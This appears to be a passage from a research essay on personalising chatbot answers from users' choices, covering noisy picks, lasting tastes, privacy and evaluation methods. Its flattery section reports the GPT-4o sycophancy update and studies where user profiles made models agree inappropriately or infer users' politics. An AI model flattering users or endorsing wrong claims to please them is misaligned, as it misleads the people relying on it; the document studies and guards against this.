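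### Side-by-side comparisons in commercial chatbots

Some commercial chatbots already ask users to choose between two answers, and a few ChatGPT users have complained about it on OpenAI's forum. Young, in *A/B Testing UX Is Actively Discouraging Feedback and Producing Garbage Data*, says the comparisons interrupt concentrated work and, on an iPad, appear in columns that cut off the text. When short of time, Young often skips both answers or picks one at random. One comparison appeared during a conversation about a father's Alzheimer's disease. The user who posted *Give users an option to opt out of response selection* deletes the chat whenever a comparison appears. The user who posted *Stupid Feature* once had to choose between two answers that differed by little more than a capital letter, and at other times between two wrong ones.

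These three complaints point to burdens that an estimate based on reading time would miss, though they come from people annoyed enough to write them and don't show how common these reactions are. An interruption can do more harm in the middle of difficult work than at the start of a conversation. Irritation can also make the picks less informative. If three picks in ten were random in the first example, users would get the right answer 74.5% of the time instead of 85%, and asking a new user would be worthwhile on that request only if the burden of asking were less than about 0.15, down from 0.25.

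The companies mostly describe this feedback as a way to improve their products for everyone. According to users who quote ChatGPT's comparison screen, OpenAI has told them that they are "giving feedback on a new version of ChatGPT" and that their choice "will help make ChatGPT better". OpenAI also says that it may train its models on consumers' conversations unless they opt out, and that people who opt out can still give feedback. Under its *Feedback* policy, Google records side-by-side votes in AI Studio, its site for trying out and building with its models, along with the conversation, both answers and the model's settings. It uses these records to improve its products and machine learning. Voting is voluntary, and the policy doesn't mention tailoring answers to the voter. Anthropic removes the link between a user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and their identity before using the ratings,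 so it can't then use them to learn that person's tastes.

When a company uses picks only in this way, the user does all the work of comparing the answers but gets only a choice of answer this time and a tiny share of any general improvement. The 25-request calculation doesn't apply to them, because their picks don't personalise their later answers. A service that does personalise from picks has a better reason to ask, and can tell users that reason when it shows them the two answers.

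## When a user's choices mislead the system

Personalising from a user's choices works only if users choose the answers they like and those answers are good for them. A user might click at random to dismiss a comparison, or might choose carefully but prefer an answer because it cites a source, without noticing that the link is dead.

### Careless picks

Careless picks make a user's preferences look weaker than they are. Nora prefers short answers to long ones by 2 logits, so she picks them 88% of the time when she pays attention. If she makes three in ten of her picks at random, she picks short answers only 77% of the time, and the system estimates her preference at 1.2 logits. It will still favour short answers, but it will take longer to become confident that she prefers them.

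Picks between ordinary answers can't show whether a user is careless or just has mild tastes. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, get round this by showing one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. Attentive users should pick the stronger model's answer more often, while people who click at random will pick each about half the time:

chance of picking the stronger model = ½ + attentiveness × (μ − ½)

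Here μ is how often fully attentive users pick the stronger model, and attentiveness runs from 0 to 1. If μ is 74%, a user with an attentiveness of 0.2 picks the stronger model only 55% of the time. The method has five steps:

1. Experts compare a few dozen pairs of answers, which gives an estimate of μ.
2. The system starts with a guess about how attentiveness varies, such as a mixture of casual and attentive users.
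3. It calculates how probable each level of attentiveness is for each user, given that guess and the user's picks.
4. It revises the guess to fit those probabilities, then repeats steps 3 and 4 until the guess stops changing.
5. It keeps the picks of users who are probably attentive enough.

The experts are needed because we can't tell from a user's choices alone how attentive the user is. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with μ at 60%, or barely attentive with μ at 100%.

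Cai and Li tested whether leaving out users who seem inattentive improves training, using 400 simulated users with 50 picks each. They trained a language model on everyone's picks, then on only the picks of the 80% of users who seemed most attentive. In one test, this filtering raised the trained model's win rate over the original from 63% to 67%. In three others, it added between 1 and 6 percentage points. When the two models were equally good, filtering made no difference, although perfect knowledge of each user's attentiveness would have raised the win rate from 59% to 67%.

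This is a reasonable way to clean pooled training data, but it's risky for personalising. Cai and Li assume that attentive users all favour the stronger model equally often. Suppose the stronger model writes long answers, the weaker one writes short answers, and Nora carefully picks the weaker model's answer 74% of the time. No level of attentiveness between 0 and 1 fits her picks, so the method gives her a score near zero. The method would discard the picks of people with unusual tastes, who have the most to gain from personalising. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking their prompts into account when preferences differ, but a new user has few picks to group by.

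In a set-up session, the service chooses the questions, so it can include checks for carelessness. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) describes two checks used in a study where people rated how similar two answers were. The study showed some pairs again after a long delay with the order reversed, and included other pairs that contained the same answer twice. Both checks would also work for preferences, provided users can say that two answers are equally good.

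Asking users to confirm their picks may not help much. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), annotators failed to notice when researchers had swapped their preferences. Reward models trained on the resulting labels showed no visible change in standard quality measures. If Nora clicks the wrong answer and later gets a prompt to confirm it, she may well do so.

### Forced picks and the order of the answers

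Arena users rejected both answers in 15% of votes and declared a tie in another 17%. If the site had required them to choose one answer, nearly a third of its picks would have been forced. Forced picks are indistinguishable from other picks in the data. When both answers to Nora's question are wrong, she may pick the shorter one because it wastes less of her time, but that is weak evidence of how long she wants a correct answer to be.

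A service can avoid most of this by adding buttons for "both bad", "about the same" and "skip". One person who replied to *Stupid Feature*, a complaint about ChatGPT's comparisons, reloads the page to get a new answer when unable to choose, and once hit the hourly message limit by doing so. A skip button would have been easier for the user and kept a reluctant pick out of the data.

The order of the answers matters little on average. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that appearing on the right adds 0.02 logits, so users pick the right-hand one of two equally good answers 50.5% of the time. But users' opposite habits can cancel out in an average. If Nora clicks the left answer whenever she is busy, and the system always puts the answer it rates higher on the left, each hurried click seems to confirm that the system is right. Putting the answers in random order turns this habit into noise. With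 enough picks, the system can also estimate each user's weight for position, as it does for tables or length.

Simulated users need the same care. Puech and colleagues use a language model to play the student. They show it every pair in both orders, with the labels A and B assigned both ways, and average the results.

### Whether tastes last

A user can also choose carefully and later prefer the other answer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten people to repeat comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%). Agreement was 74% when they had originally called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

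These figures don't show that anyone's tastes changed. In the Bradley-Terry model, a user who favours one answer by 1.4 logits picks it about 80% of the time. If that user sees the same pair twice, they make the same choice both times with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, even if their tastes stay the same. The low agreement on slight preferences is still a good reason to let users say how strongly they prefer an answer, and to give slight preferences less weight.

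The Arena data can't settle how long tastes last either. Fradkin and colleagues treat every vote as separate, so two very different populations could explain the spread they estimate in tastes for tables:

- Each person has a fixed taste for tables, and people differ from one another.
- Everyone is alike in the long run, but each person's taste for tables varies from day to day.

What a system learns about Nora today will help it next month in the first population but will be useless by then in the second. Arena links some votes to the same voter, but mostly within one sitting. If Nora dislikes tables all afternoon, her votes from that afternoon will agree in either population.

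Repeated choices over weeks or months would show whether users' tastes are fixed or new each day. Suppose each user chooses between otherwise equal answers with and without a table, then does so again a month later with a new question. The two choices should agree 56% of the time if tastes are fixed and 50% of the time if they are new each day. Telling these apart reliably would take roughly 500 users. For links, where the estimated spread of tastes is much wider, the figures are 65% and 50%, and about 100 users would be enough.

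Probably only part of a user's taste for tables lasts. If half of the variance in that taste lasts, knowing a user's lasting taste is worth 0.15 logits, compared with 0.24 if all of it does. A system can allow for this by giving old picks less weight, so that its estimate for a user who has been away drifts back towards the average. It should also avoid treating one afternoon's unusual picks as a lasting change. If Nora picks long answers while choosing a heat pump, the subject may be the reason.

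### When people prefer a worse answer

Even when a user chooses carefully and their tastes don't change, the resulting answers can be worse in ways the user doesn't see. In Fradkin and colleagues' simulation, the router that was given each user's exact tastes chose models with an average score of 63 on an index of seven benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 70, and the router that used only the prompt chose models averaging 68.

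This is weaker evidence of harm than it looks, because differences between models account for only 9% of the variation in answers' accuracy scores. A model with a lower benchmark score can easily give the more accurate answer to a particular question. The router also takes each answer's accuracy into account, but it uses the user's own weight on accuracy. That weight is zero for an estimated 16% of users, so for them the router can rank a well-formatted wrong answer above a correct one.

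Links are a clearer problem, since the choice model gives higher scores even for broken ones. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied votes on models that search the web. Answers with more citations tended to win. For about 800 conversations, a language model checked whether the cited pages supported the claims. In a Bradley-Terry model, the coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. These correlations may partly reflect other qualities of the answers, but they suggest that many voters don't open the links.

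Some users judge citations carefully. *SciArena* (2025) found that users of a platform for questions about scientific literature clearly preferred citations that support the text. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that human judges penalised answers whose citations didn't match their reference lists, and preferred fewer citations overall. A user who picks an answer with links may therefore have checked them, or may only have thought the answer looked trustworthy. The choice alone doesn't show which, so the system should check the links itself.

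In tutoring, a student who always picks a short, accurate cheat sheet over guiding questions may finish the homework sooner but remember less of it. Puech and colleagues warn that the style students prefer may not be the one that best helps them learn. They did not measure learning, so CODuel's success at reducing regret doesn't show that it would be a good tutor.

### Flattery

In the best-known case of user feedback making a chatbot worse, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. In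 an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

This feedback was pooled across users, so the case doesn't show that individual taste profiles cause flattery. OpenAI saw some cases where a user's stored memories made the flattery worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect. The case is more relevant to testing. Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, whose ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage suggested that they liked it.

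More recent experiments test personal profiles directly. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,298 messages designed to get a model to agree with a particular fictional user, and gave them to 14 models with and without a one-paragraph profile of that user. A language model then judged whether each answer agreed with the user when it should have corrected or challenged them.

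| What came before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| The user's profile | +7.0 points |
| The user's profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.4 points |
| A long technical conversation only | −1.5 points |

Another person's profile made little difference, so the effect depends on the profile matching the user. The effect was positive for all 14 models but ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini.

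Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 students who used a chatbot for their everyday questions. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. With a memory profile made from a student's conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 45 percentage points more likely to suggest no wrongdoing at all. The increase was 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini, while GPT 5.1 showed no significant change.

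The full conversations had much smaller effects, between 2 and 12 points, on the three models that changed. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise, which came with the profile, may matter more than the information about the user. This is somewhat reassuring for style profiles, because an instruction like "Do not use tables" neither describes the user nor asks the model to please them. But neither study tested a profile made up only of style instructions.

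A system could also learn to flatter users from their picks. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded 12,759 Arena votes on conversations in which the user had made a claim. The preferred answer was more agreeable than the other in 28% of them and less agreeable in 20%. Much of this is harmless, since an answer should agree with a correct claim. But for moral and interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid, the gap between the two shares was 23 points. In Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries, the gap for such claims was slightly negative, so the preference isn't universal. A system that learns its own features from picks could learn agreement as one of them, and then give more agreeable answers to the users who pick such answers.

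People also don't always want an answer that draws on their profile. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* took questions from 87 people and compared answers written with and without each person's memories. When the model was told to use memories wherever relevant, people preferred the personalised answer 39% of the time and the ordinary one 42%. When it was encouraged to use them whenever possible, the figures were 35% and 49%.

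### How far a right to one's own taste goes

A good reply to these worries is that Nora is an adult, and if she likes short answers without tables, a chatbot shouldn't decide that long ones would be better for her. Without personalisation, it would still impose a style on her, one chosen for the average user. OpenAI made a similar point after withdrawing its update, when it said that one default can't suit 500 million people.

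The reply is convincing when the user would still want the answer after learning what was wrong with it or missing from it. Nora knows that a short answer leaves things out, and she prefers it anyway. But someone who picks an answer for its sources would probably change their mind on learning that the links were dead. So would someone who asks whether a business plan is sound and picks an answer that praises it, on learning that the plan will lose money. It is legitimate to want an encouraging tone, and an encouraging answer can still include the fact that the plan will lose money.

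The test is harder to apply to omissions. If Nora asks how to clean her heat pump, the answer should include the warning to switch off the power first, even though she prefers short answers, because she would want the warning if she realised it was missing. For a student, the cheat sheet is fine for looking up a formula at work but a poor choice before an exam, so the tutor needs to find out what the student will use it for.

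A service should not accept errors in its answers even when it estimates that a user puts little weight on accuracy. Some users with low estimates may have missed the mistakes in the answers they chose, and few would pick an answer they knew to be wrong.

### Safeguards

The most important safeguard is to personalise style while holding accuracy fixed. Giving every user the average weight on accuracy isn't enough. In the example below, Nora has the same tastes for length as before, and the loss from errors comes from Fradkin and colleagues' estimates for the average user.

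| Answer | Accuracy score | Value of its length to Nora | Loss from errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 5 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Medium | 9 | 1.5 | 0.13 | 1.37 |
| Long | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The system gives Nora the short answer, despite its serious errors, because her preference for brevity outweighs them. A better rule is to discard any answer whose accuracy score is well below the highest, then use her preferences to choose among the rest. If the allowed gap is one point, she gets the medium answer. The system could also have the most accurate model write a shorter version, and check that too.

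The rule can be no more reliable than the grader. In Fradkin and colleagues' regrading check, the second model put only 46% of the answers with middling scores in the same band. A service should use more than one check when an answer falls near the cut-off. It should also open every link before showing it to the user, and give no credit for one that fails or doesn't support the claim.

A service can limit flattery by keeping biography and opinions out of the profile it uses for style. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest restricting, rewriting or leaving out profiles when a question calls for correction. The service can also answer a sample of questions with and without the profile and compare the claims in the answers. *OP-Bench* (2026) lists useful questions to include: those that contain factual errors related to the user's profile, exaggerate the user's values, or ask about memories the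 user never shared.

Users should be able to see their profile, correct it and switch it off. For tutors, Puech and colleagues recommend a narrower control that lets students see and change the teaching style. A line like "You prefer short answers, based on 12 choices" is easy to check, and a "not today" button would handle temporary wishes. But people who don't notice swapped preferences may also accept a wrong profile. Showing two sample answers, one with the profile and one without, would give Nora something more concrete to judge.

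The service also needs evidence that doesn't come from picks. A tutor can test students a week later, and a general chatbot can ask whether its instructions fixed the problem. Higher usage isn't a good substitute, because people may also return to a chatbot that flatters them.

### What a taste profile can disclose

Someone could use even a list of style weights to guess at things Nora never meant to share. They might take a strong preference for simple words as a sign that she has difficulty reading or is still learning the language. In a tutoring system, a teacher or employer could conclude from her need for small steps that she is struggling. These guesses are unreliable, which can make acting on them more harmful.

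The risk grows when the answers differ in content. In the survey of 15,000 people described earlier, some answers appealed to religious tradition and others to secular reasoning. A record of someone's choices between such answers is close to a record of their beliefs. A system that draws on earlier users' tastes also infers preferences that Nora never expressed, and these may be wrong if she is unlike those users.

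A model can infer more about a user from the text around the picks than from the picks alone. Jain and colleagues asked two models to infer each student's politics from an average of 90 everyday questions and their answers. By the students' own ratings, GPT 4.1 Mini was reasonably accurate for 71% of them and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45%. Both models were better at inferring personality. When a model inferred a student's politics correctly, its explanations of policy also moved closer to the student's views. The models made these inferences from whole conversations, so the percentages don't apply to a bare list of style weights.

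A service can reduce the risk by storing the weights and deleting the questions and answers behind them, but then it can't re-estimate Nora's tastes if it later changes the features. It can also keep the profile on her device, avoid pairs that test political or religious views, and send an outside model only the instructions that the current question needs, such as "keep the answer short" for a question about heat pumps.

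## Testing a personalised system

A taste profile is worth the effort and the risk only if it gives Nora better answers than she would get without it. A developer can test this in five steps:

1. Set aside some users and some prompts before training anything.
2. Fix how many choices each new user makes.
3. Pick baselines that might do as well without learning anyone's tastes.
4. Pick measures, and decide in advance which one matters most.
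5. Repeat the comparison with people.

### New users, new prompts and a fixed number of choices

A system can look good on familiar users because it has already learned about them, and on familiar prompts because it has seen which answers people liked. To rule out both, Shenfeld and colleagues split their data into four parts:

| | Prompts used in training | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Users in the training data | Training set | Validation set |
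| New users | Calibration set | Test set |

PReF learns its base functions from the training set. It then estimates each new user's tastes from their picks in the calibration set and predicts their picks in the test set.

Results for CODuel, the tutoring method, show why it matters to test with both new topics and new students. With new topics but the student profiles that Puech and colleagues had used during development, CODuel removed 54% of the avoidable regret of random pairs. When the students were also new, it removed only 44% to 48%.

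The prompts should also resemble those that users might write. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, rewrote standard coding tasks to suit four types of user, then had language models judge the answers from each user's point of view. For a beginner, GPT-5.1 won 3% of comparisons with the smaller GPT-OSS-20B on the original tasks, and 6% when the tasks were reworded with no user in mind. On tasks rewritten for the beginner, it won 77%. No real beginners took part, but such a large change suggests that results on standard prompts may not hold for a service's own users.

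The developer should then give every method the same number of picks from each new user and report results after several numbers of picks, such as 0, 5, 10, 20 and 40. Results after only one number of picks can be misleading, since PReF and VPL performed equally well after five picks but not after twenty. The result with no picks shows how well the system performs before it has learned anything about the user.

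### What each baseline rules out

Personalised answers can beat ordinary ones for reasons that have nothing to do with the user. Each baseline below tests one alternative explanation.

| Baseline | What the system rules out by beating it |
|---|---|
| One model's ordinary answers for everyone | Users would be just as happy with the existing product |
| The best answer for the average user, from the same candidate pool | The system only finds answers that most people like |
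| The best of several draws from one model | The gain comes from having more attempts |
| A system prompt (standing instructions to the model) that the user wrote | Users could get the same result by stating their tastes |
| The same number of picks from random pairs | Careful questioning teaches the system nothing extra |
| Another user's profile | The profile improves answers for anyone |

The comparison is fair only if the system and the baseline generate the same number of answers, as in Fradkin and colleagues' ten-draws control. I think the average-user baseline is the most important one to include, but the PReF volunteer study didn't have it.

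Swapping profiles between users is an easy test to add because it needs no new training. If users like the answers just as much with someone else's profile, the system isn't really personalising.

### PReF against users' own instructions

In the PRISM test of PReF, answers that followed users' own written instructions beat non-personalised ones 61.9% of the time, compared with 76.7% for PReF after five picks. Shenfeld and colleagues didn't compare the two sets of answers directly. In their instructions, one participant asked for "an attentive listener and a loyal Canadian friend" who gives honest feedback and keeps answers concise.

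Each simulated user's profile included these instructions along with the person's values, background and ratings of what mattered to them in a model. The simulated users' choices could therefore reveal wishes that the instructions left out. Real people's choices can do this too, but they also depend on moods and habits that no profile contains.

PReF also had the advantage of learning its base functions from tens of thousands of picks by simulated users of the same kind, so it could learn what these users liked in general, which one person's instructions can't convey. The results for ordinary pooled training, which fits a single reward model for everyone, suggest that this mattered. PReF's win rate on PRISM was only about 10 points above the single model's, so the single model must have won about 67% of the time. That is 5 points more than the users' own instructions achieved, even though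 the single model had no information about the user. Only about two thirds of PReF's 15-point lead over written instructions therefore seems to come from personalising.

A better test would give the user's instructions to a system that had also learned from everyone's picks. It would let people revise their instructions after seeing a few answers, because PReF learns from five picks, while a user who writes a system prompt in advance has only one chance to say what they want.

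### Why the measures disagree

Developers can measure how accurately a system predicts users' choices, how often users prefer the answers it gives them to a baseline's, or how much regret builds up over a session. A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

Accuracy is the easiest to measure, because the picks already exist. But it counts every pair equally, while a system that serves one answer only needs to find the best. Suppose a reward model ranks ten answers for Nora perfectly, except that it puts the worst one first. It orders 36 of the 45 pairs correctly, an accuracy of 80%, but serves her the worst answer. Another model that puts the best answer first and ranks the other nine backwards serves her the best answer, though its accuracy is only 20%.

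Accuracy also has a ceiling that depends on how consistently people choose. If the user's preference between the two answers in every pair is only half a logit, a system with perfect knowledge of the user predicts just 62% of choices correctly. The 60% or so that many methods reach on PRISM could be close to the ceiling or far below it, and finding out requires asking the same people to judge the same pairs again.

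In practice, a reward model's accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of the answers users receive. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between the two for ordinary reward models. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (2025) tested personalised ones by using them to guide a model's writing. The rank correlation between their accuracy and how well they guided the writing was 0.08 to 0.31, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Some methods that differed by 20 points in accuracy guided answers almost equally well.

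Win rate measures the answers a user receives, but usually only after the system has finished learning. Suppose one system shows Nora a short and a long answer to each of her first 12 questions, then always gives her the short one. A second system always gives her a single medium-length answer. After the first 12 questions, the first system's answers win 62% of comparisons with the second's. But its 12 pairs added 24 logits of strong regret, while the second system adds only 0.5 per question, so Nora has to ask more than 48 questions before the first system has the lower total regret.

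Regret is difficult to measure because it depends on the utility of answers the user never saw. Puech and colleagues could calculate it because their simulated students judged all 15 pairs of teaching styles for every question, whereas a real student makes only one choice. Win rate against a strong baseline is therefore the better main measure for tests with people, reported alongside the number of questions and the time they take.

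### Personalized RewardBench

*Personalized RewardBench*, from April 2026, tests whether reward models can identify the answer that suits a particular user. It has 2,830 questions, each from a different user, about arts, lifestyle and society. Each question comes with a list of points the user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered these points and another that avoided them. Human annotators rated how well the answers met the user's wishes, giving the first kind 4.8 to 4.9 out of 5 and the second kind 1.4 to 1.5.

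The answers were meant to be equally good in other ways, but the annotators gave those that ignored the user's wishes average scores of 4.3 to 4.7 for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, against 4.9 to 5.0 for the others. A reward model can therefore do better than chance just by picking the generally better answer.

The best accuracy in any subject was 75.9%, from Gemini 3 Flash, but the models in the main test received no information about the user. When Gemini 3 Flash had the list of points the user wanted, its accuracy was 98% to 99%. Working out those points from a user's history is still hard. Adding the raw history to the input lowered general reward models' accuracy. They did better when another model first turned the history into a list of points the user probably wanted.

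The paper also tested whether benchmark accuracy predicts the quality of served answers. Six reward models each picked the best of 16 answers from a small language model, and a larger model scored the picks against the user's list. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and these scores was 0.26, and it was 0.37 when the reward models trained the small model instead of picking among its answers. The most accurate reward model served the best answers, but the least accurate, at 54%, came second.

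I don't think six models are enough to support the conclusion in *Personalized RewardBench* that its scores faithfully predict performance. With so few models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The benchmark does better than two older ones, whose correlations were 0.03 to 0.14, but a developer should still test the served answers directly. Because each user has only one question, the benchmark can't measure how well a system learns from a series of picks.

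### The shortage of shared judgements

PRISM is one of the few public datasets that link many people's judgements to detailed profiles. Its 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, wrote their own prompts in 2023 and rated up to four models' answers on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". They then continued the conversation with the model they rated highest. The dataset has 8,011 conversations and 68,371 ratings. Models had to keep their answers under 50 words, so PRISM is of little use for studying a taste for length like Nora's.

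Since everyone wrote their own prompts, almost no two people judged the same pair of answers. If Nora picks a short answer about heat pumps and Tom picks a long one about tax, their choices may differ because of the people or the questions. When many people judge the same pair, different questions can't explain their disagreement, and having people judge some pairs again shows how much of the remaining disagreement is chance. Shenfeld and colleagues call collecting a large dataset of this kind an important goal.

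PersonalLLM avoids the problem by using simulated users instead of human ones. Each simulated user is a weighted mixture of existing reward models, so every user can score every answer. This lets researchers check whether a method can recover tastes they already know. But those tastes can only be blends of the reward models' scores, and the reward models were mostly trained to give high scores to answers that people in general like.

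A small new dataset could help a lot. Each participant could judge 20 pairs that everyone sees and 20 answers to their own prompts, then judge a few of the shared pairs again a month later.

### Returning PRISM participants

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited PRISM's participants back two years later, and 530 took part. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which. All four were versions of Llama, two of them tuned from the ordinary version.

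| Model | Share of first answers preferred | Rating out of 100, compared with the ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 22.0% | 0 |
| Model with a description of the user in its system prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |
| Model tuned on everyone's PRISM ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Model tuned on the same ratings, with a learned vector for each user | 31.8% | +5.8 |

Comparison with the third model shows that personalising accounts for only about 1.5 points of the 5.8-point gain, although PRISM has an average of 46 ratings per person to learn from. Without that model, the whole gain would appear to come from personalising.

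The poor result for system prompts leaves open whether steering works. The descriptions listed demographics, in some cases with a summary of the person's stated wishes and past ratings, and the models were small by current standards. Their answers were also the shortest, and people preferred longer ones. After an adjustment for length, these models were no longer significantly less likely to be someone's first choice. Kirk and colleagues expect prompting to work better with leading models.

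The measures gave different results here too. Ratings and the amount people said they would pay for each model identified the same favourite 72% of the time. Behaviour, such as which model people wrote to first, matched their stated favourite only 30% to 39% of the time, not far above the 25% expected by chance. A service that infers satisfaction from behaviour alone could easily choose the wrong system.

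### How far to trust simulated users

Most results in this field come from language models simulating users. Puech and colleagues checked their simulated students on 204 pairs of answers. Two of them read each student's profile and chose the answer they thought that student would prefer. The language model's choices matched one researcher's on 74.0% of pairs and the other's on 73.0%, while the two researchers' choices matched each other on 69.6%.

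This shows that the model can predict a described student's choice about as well as a second human reader can. It doesn't show that the model is better, since the 95% interval for the difference runs from −2.5 to +10 points, or that real students would make these choices. The model and both readers worked from the same paragraph, and one of the readers had written the profiles. A real student has tastes that the paragraph leaves out, and may not have the ones it includes. Two larger language models agreed with the readers about as often as this one did, so a stronger simulator probably wouldn't help much without better information about the student.

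Kirk and colleagues could compare simulated users with the people they were meant to represent. They gave GPT-4o each participant's profile and had it rank the same four models.

| How the ranking was made | Identified the person's favourite model |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| GPT-4o, after holding its own conversations | 32% |
| GPT-4o, after reading the person's conversations | 40% |
| The person's own ratings from the same session | 69% |

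Averaged over everyone, the simulated rankings matched the human results much better, with a correlation of 0.98 or more, but that correlation covers only four models. In the version that read the real conversations, GPT-4o also ranked the model tuned on everyone's ratings above the personalised one, reversing the human result on the comparison that matters most here. PReF's results on PRISM rely on the same kind of simulation, so the same doubts apply to them.

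A simulated user's bias towards models it sees early is easy to reduce. After holding its own conversations, GPT-4o ranked the first model it saw best 45% of the time and the last one 7% of the time, while people showed only a slight preference for the last. Showing the models in every order and averaging the results removes most of this bias. The simulated users' lack of variety is harder to fix. They talked about a narrower range of topics than real people did, and avoided sensitive ones such as abortion. A test population like this may include too few of the unusual users who need personalisation most.

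Newer models don't necessarily solve the problem. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested whether four language models could predict which parts of a system's personalised research reports users would like. The models did no better than always guessing the most common verdict.

Simulated users are still useful for finding bugs and discarding methods that fail even under ideal conditions. A developer can also repeat a simulation with a different model simulating the users. When Puech and colleagues did this, CODuel stayed first on all three sets of students, but the runner-up changed on two of them. I would trust a large lead that remains when the model changes, but not a ranking of methods with similar results.

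### A live trial

Kirk and colleagues compared finished models in one session of about 52 minutes. To decide how often to ask, a service needs to compare policies over weeks, with users assigned to groups at random:

| Group | What its users see |
|---|---|
| Always ask | Two answers to every question |
| Ask, then serve | Two answers to each of the first ten questions, then one that suits the user |
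| Ask when unsure | Two answers only when the expected benefit exceeds a fixed threshold |
| Never ask | One answer that suits the average user |
| Ask, but ignore the picks | Two answers to each of the first ten questions, then one that suits the average user |

The last group, whose picks are ignored, is included because people may like being consulted. Participants in *PRISM-X* rated the acceptability of personalisation from explicit judgements and stated wishes at an average of 74 out of 100, compared with 53 for personalisation from passively collected information. If the "ask, then serve" group is happier than the "ask, but ignore the picks" group, the difference is due to the learned tastes. Participants in the test should know that the service might not use their picks.

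The service has to randomise users rather than questions, because a pick today changes the answers next week. Every group should use the same underlying models. The trial could run for eight weeks and measure:

- **Satisfaction.** Everyone answers the same short question once a week. Asking only after a pick would favour "always ask", since those users have just chosen the answer they liked.
- **Time.** The clock runs from sending a question until the user has what they need, including waiting, reading a second answer and asking for corrections.
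- **Answer quality.** Graders who don't know the group check a sample of answers for errors, dead links, missing warnings and flattery.

A test should collect some ratings a few days after the user receives the answer. In the deployment described in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), people often revised their first rating after acting on an answer, especially for accuracy and relevance. If Nora rates an answer highly because it is short, but her heat pump still rattles after she follows it, her first rating was too high.

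On one request in fifty in every group, the service could also ask the user to choose between the answer it would serve and the best one for the average user. The system must not train on these choices. They would give a win rate that is comparable across groups, and show whether the benefit of personalisation grows or fades. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) describes another useful check, in which 34 people tried to tell an assistant's personalised responses from generic ones in everyday situations. If users can't tell the difference, a gain in satisfaction probably has another cause.

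The trial would have to be large. If users' average ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points out of 100, the usual 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two groups requires about 390 users per group. Detecting the 1.5 points that personalising added in *PRISM-X* requires about 1,570 per group, or nearly 8,000 for all five groups.

The analysis should include everyone assigned to a group, even those who stop using the service. If constant questions drive away the users who hate them, those left in the "always ask" group will look unusually satisfied.
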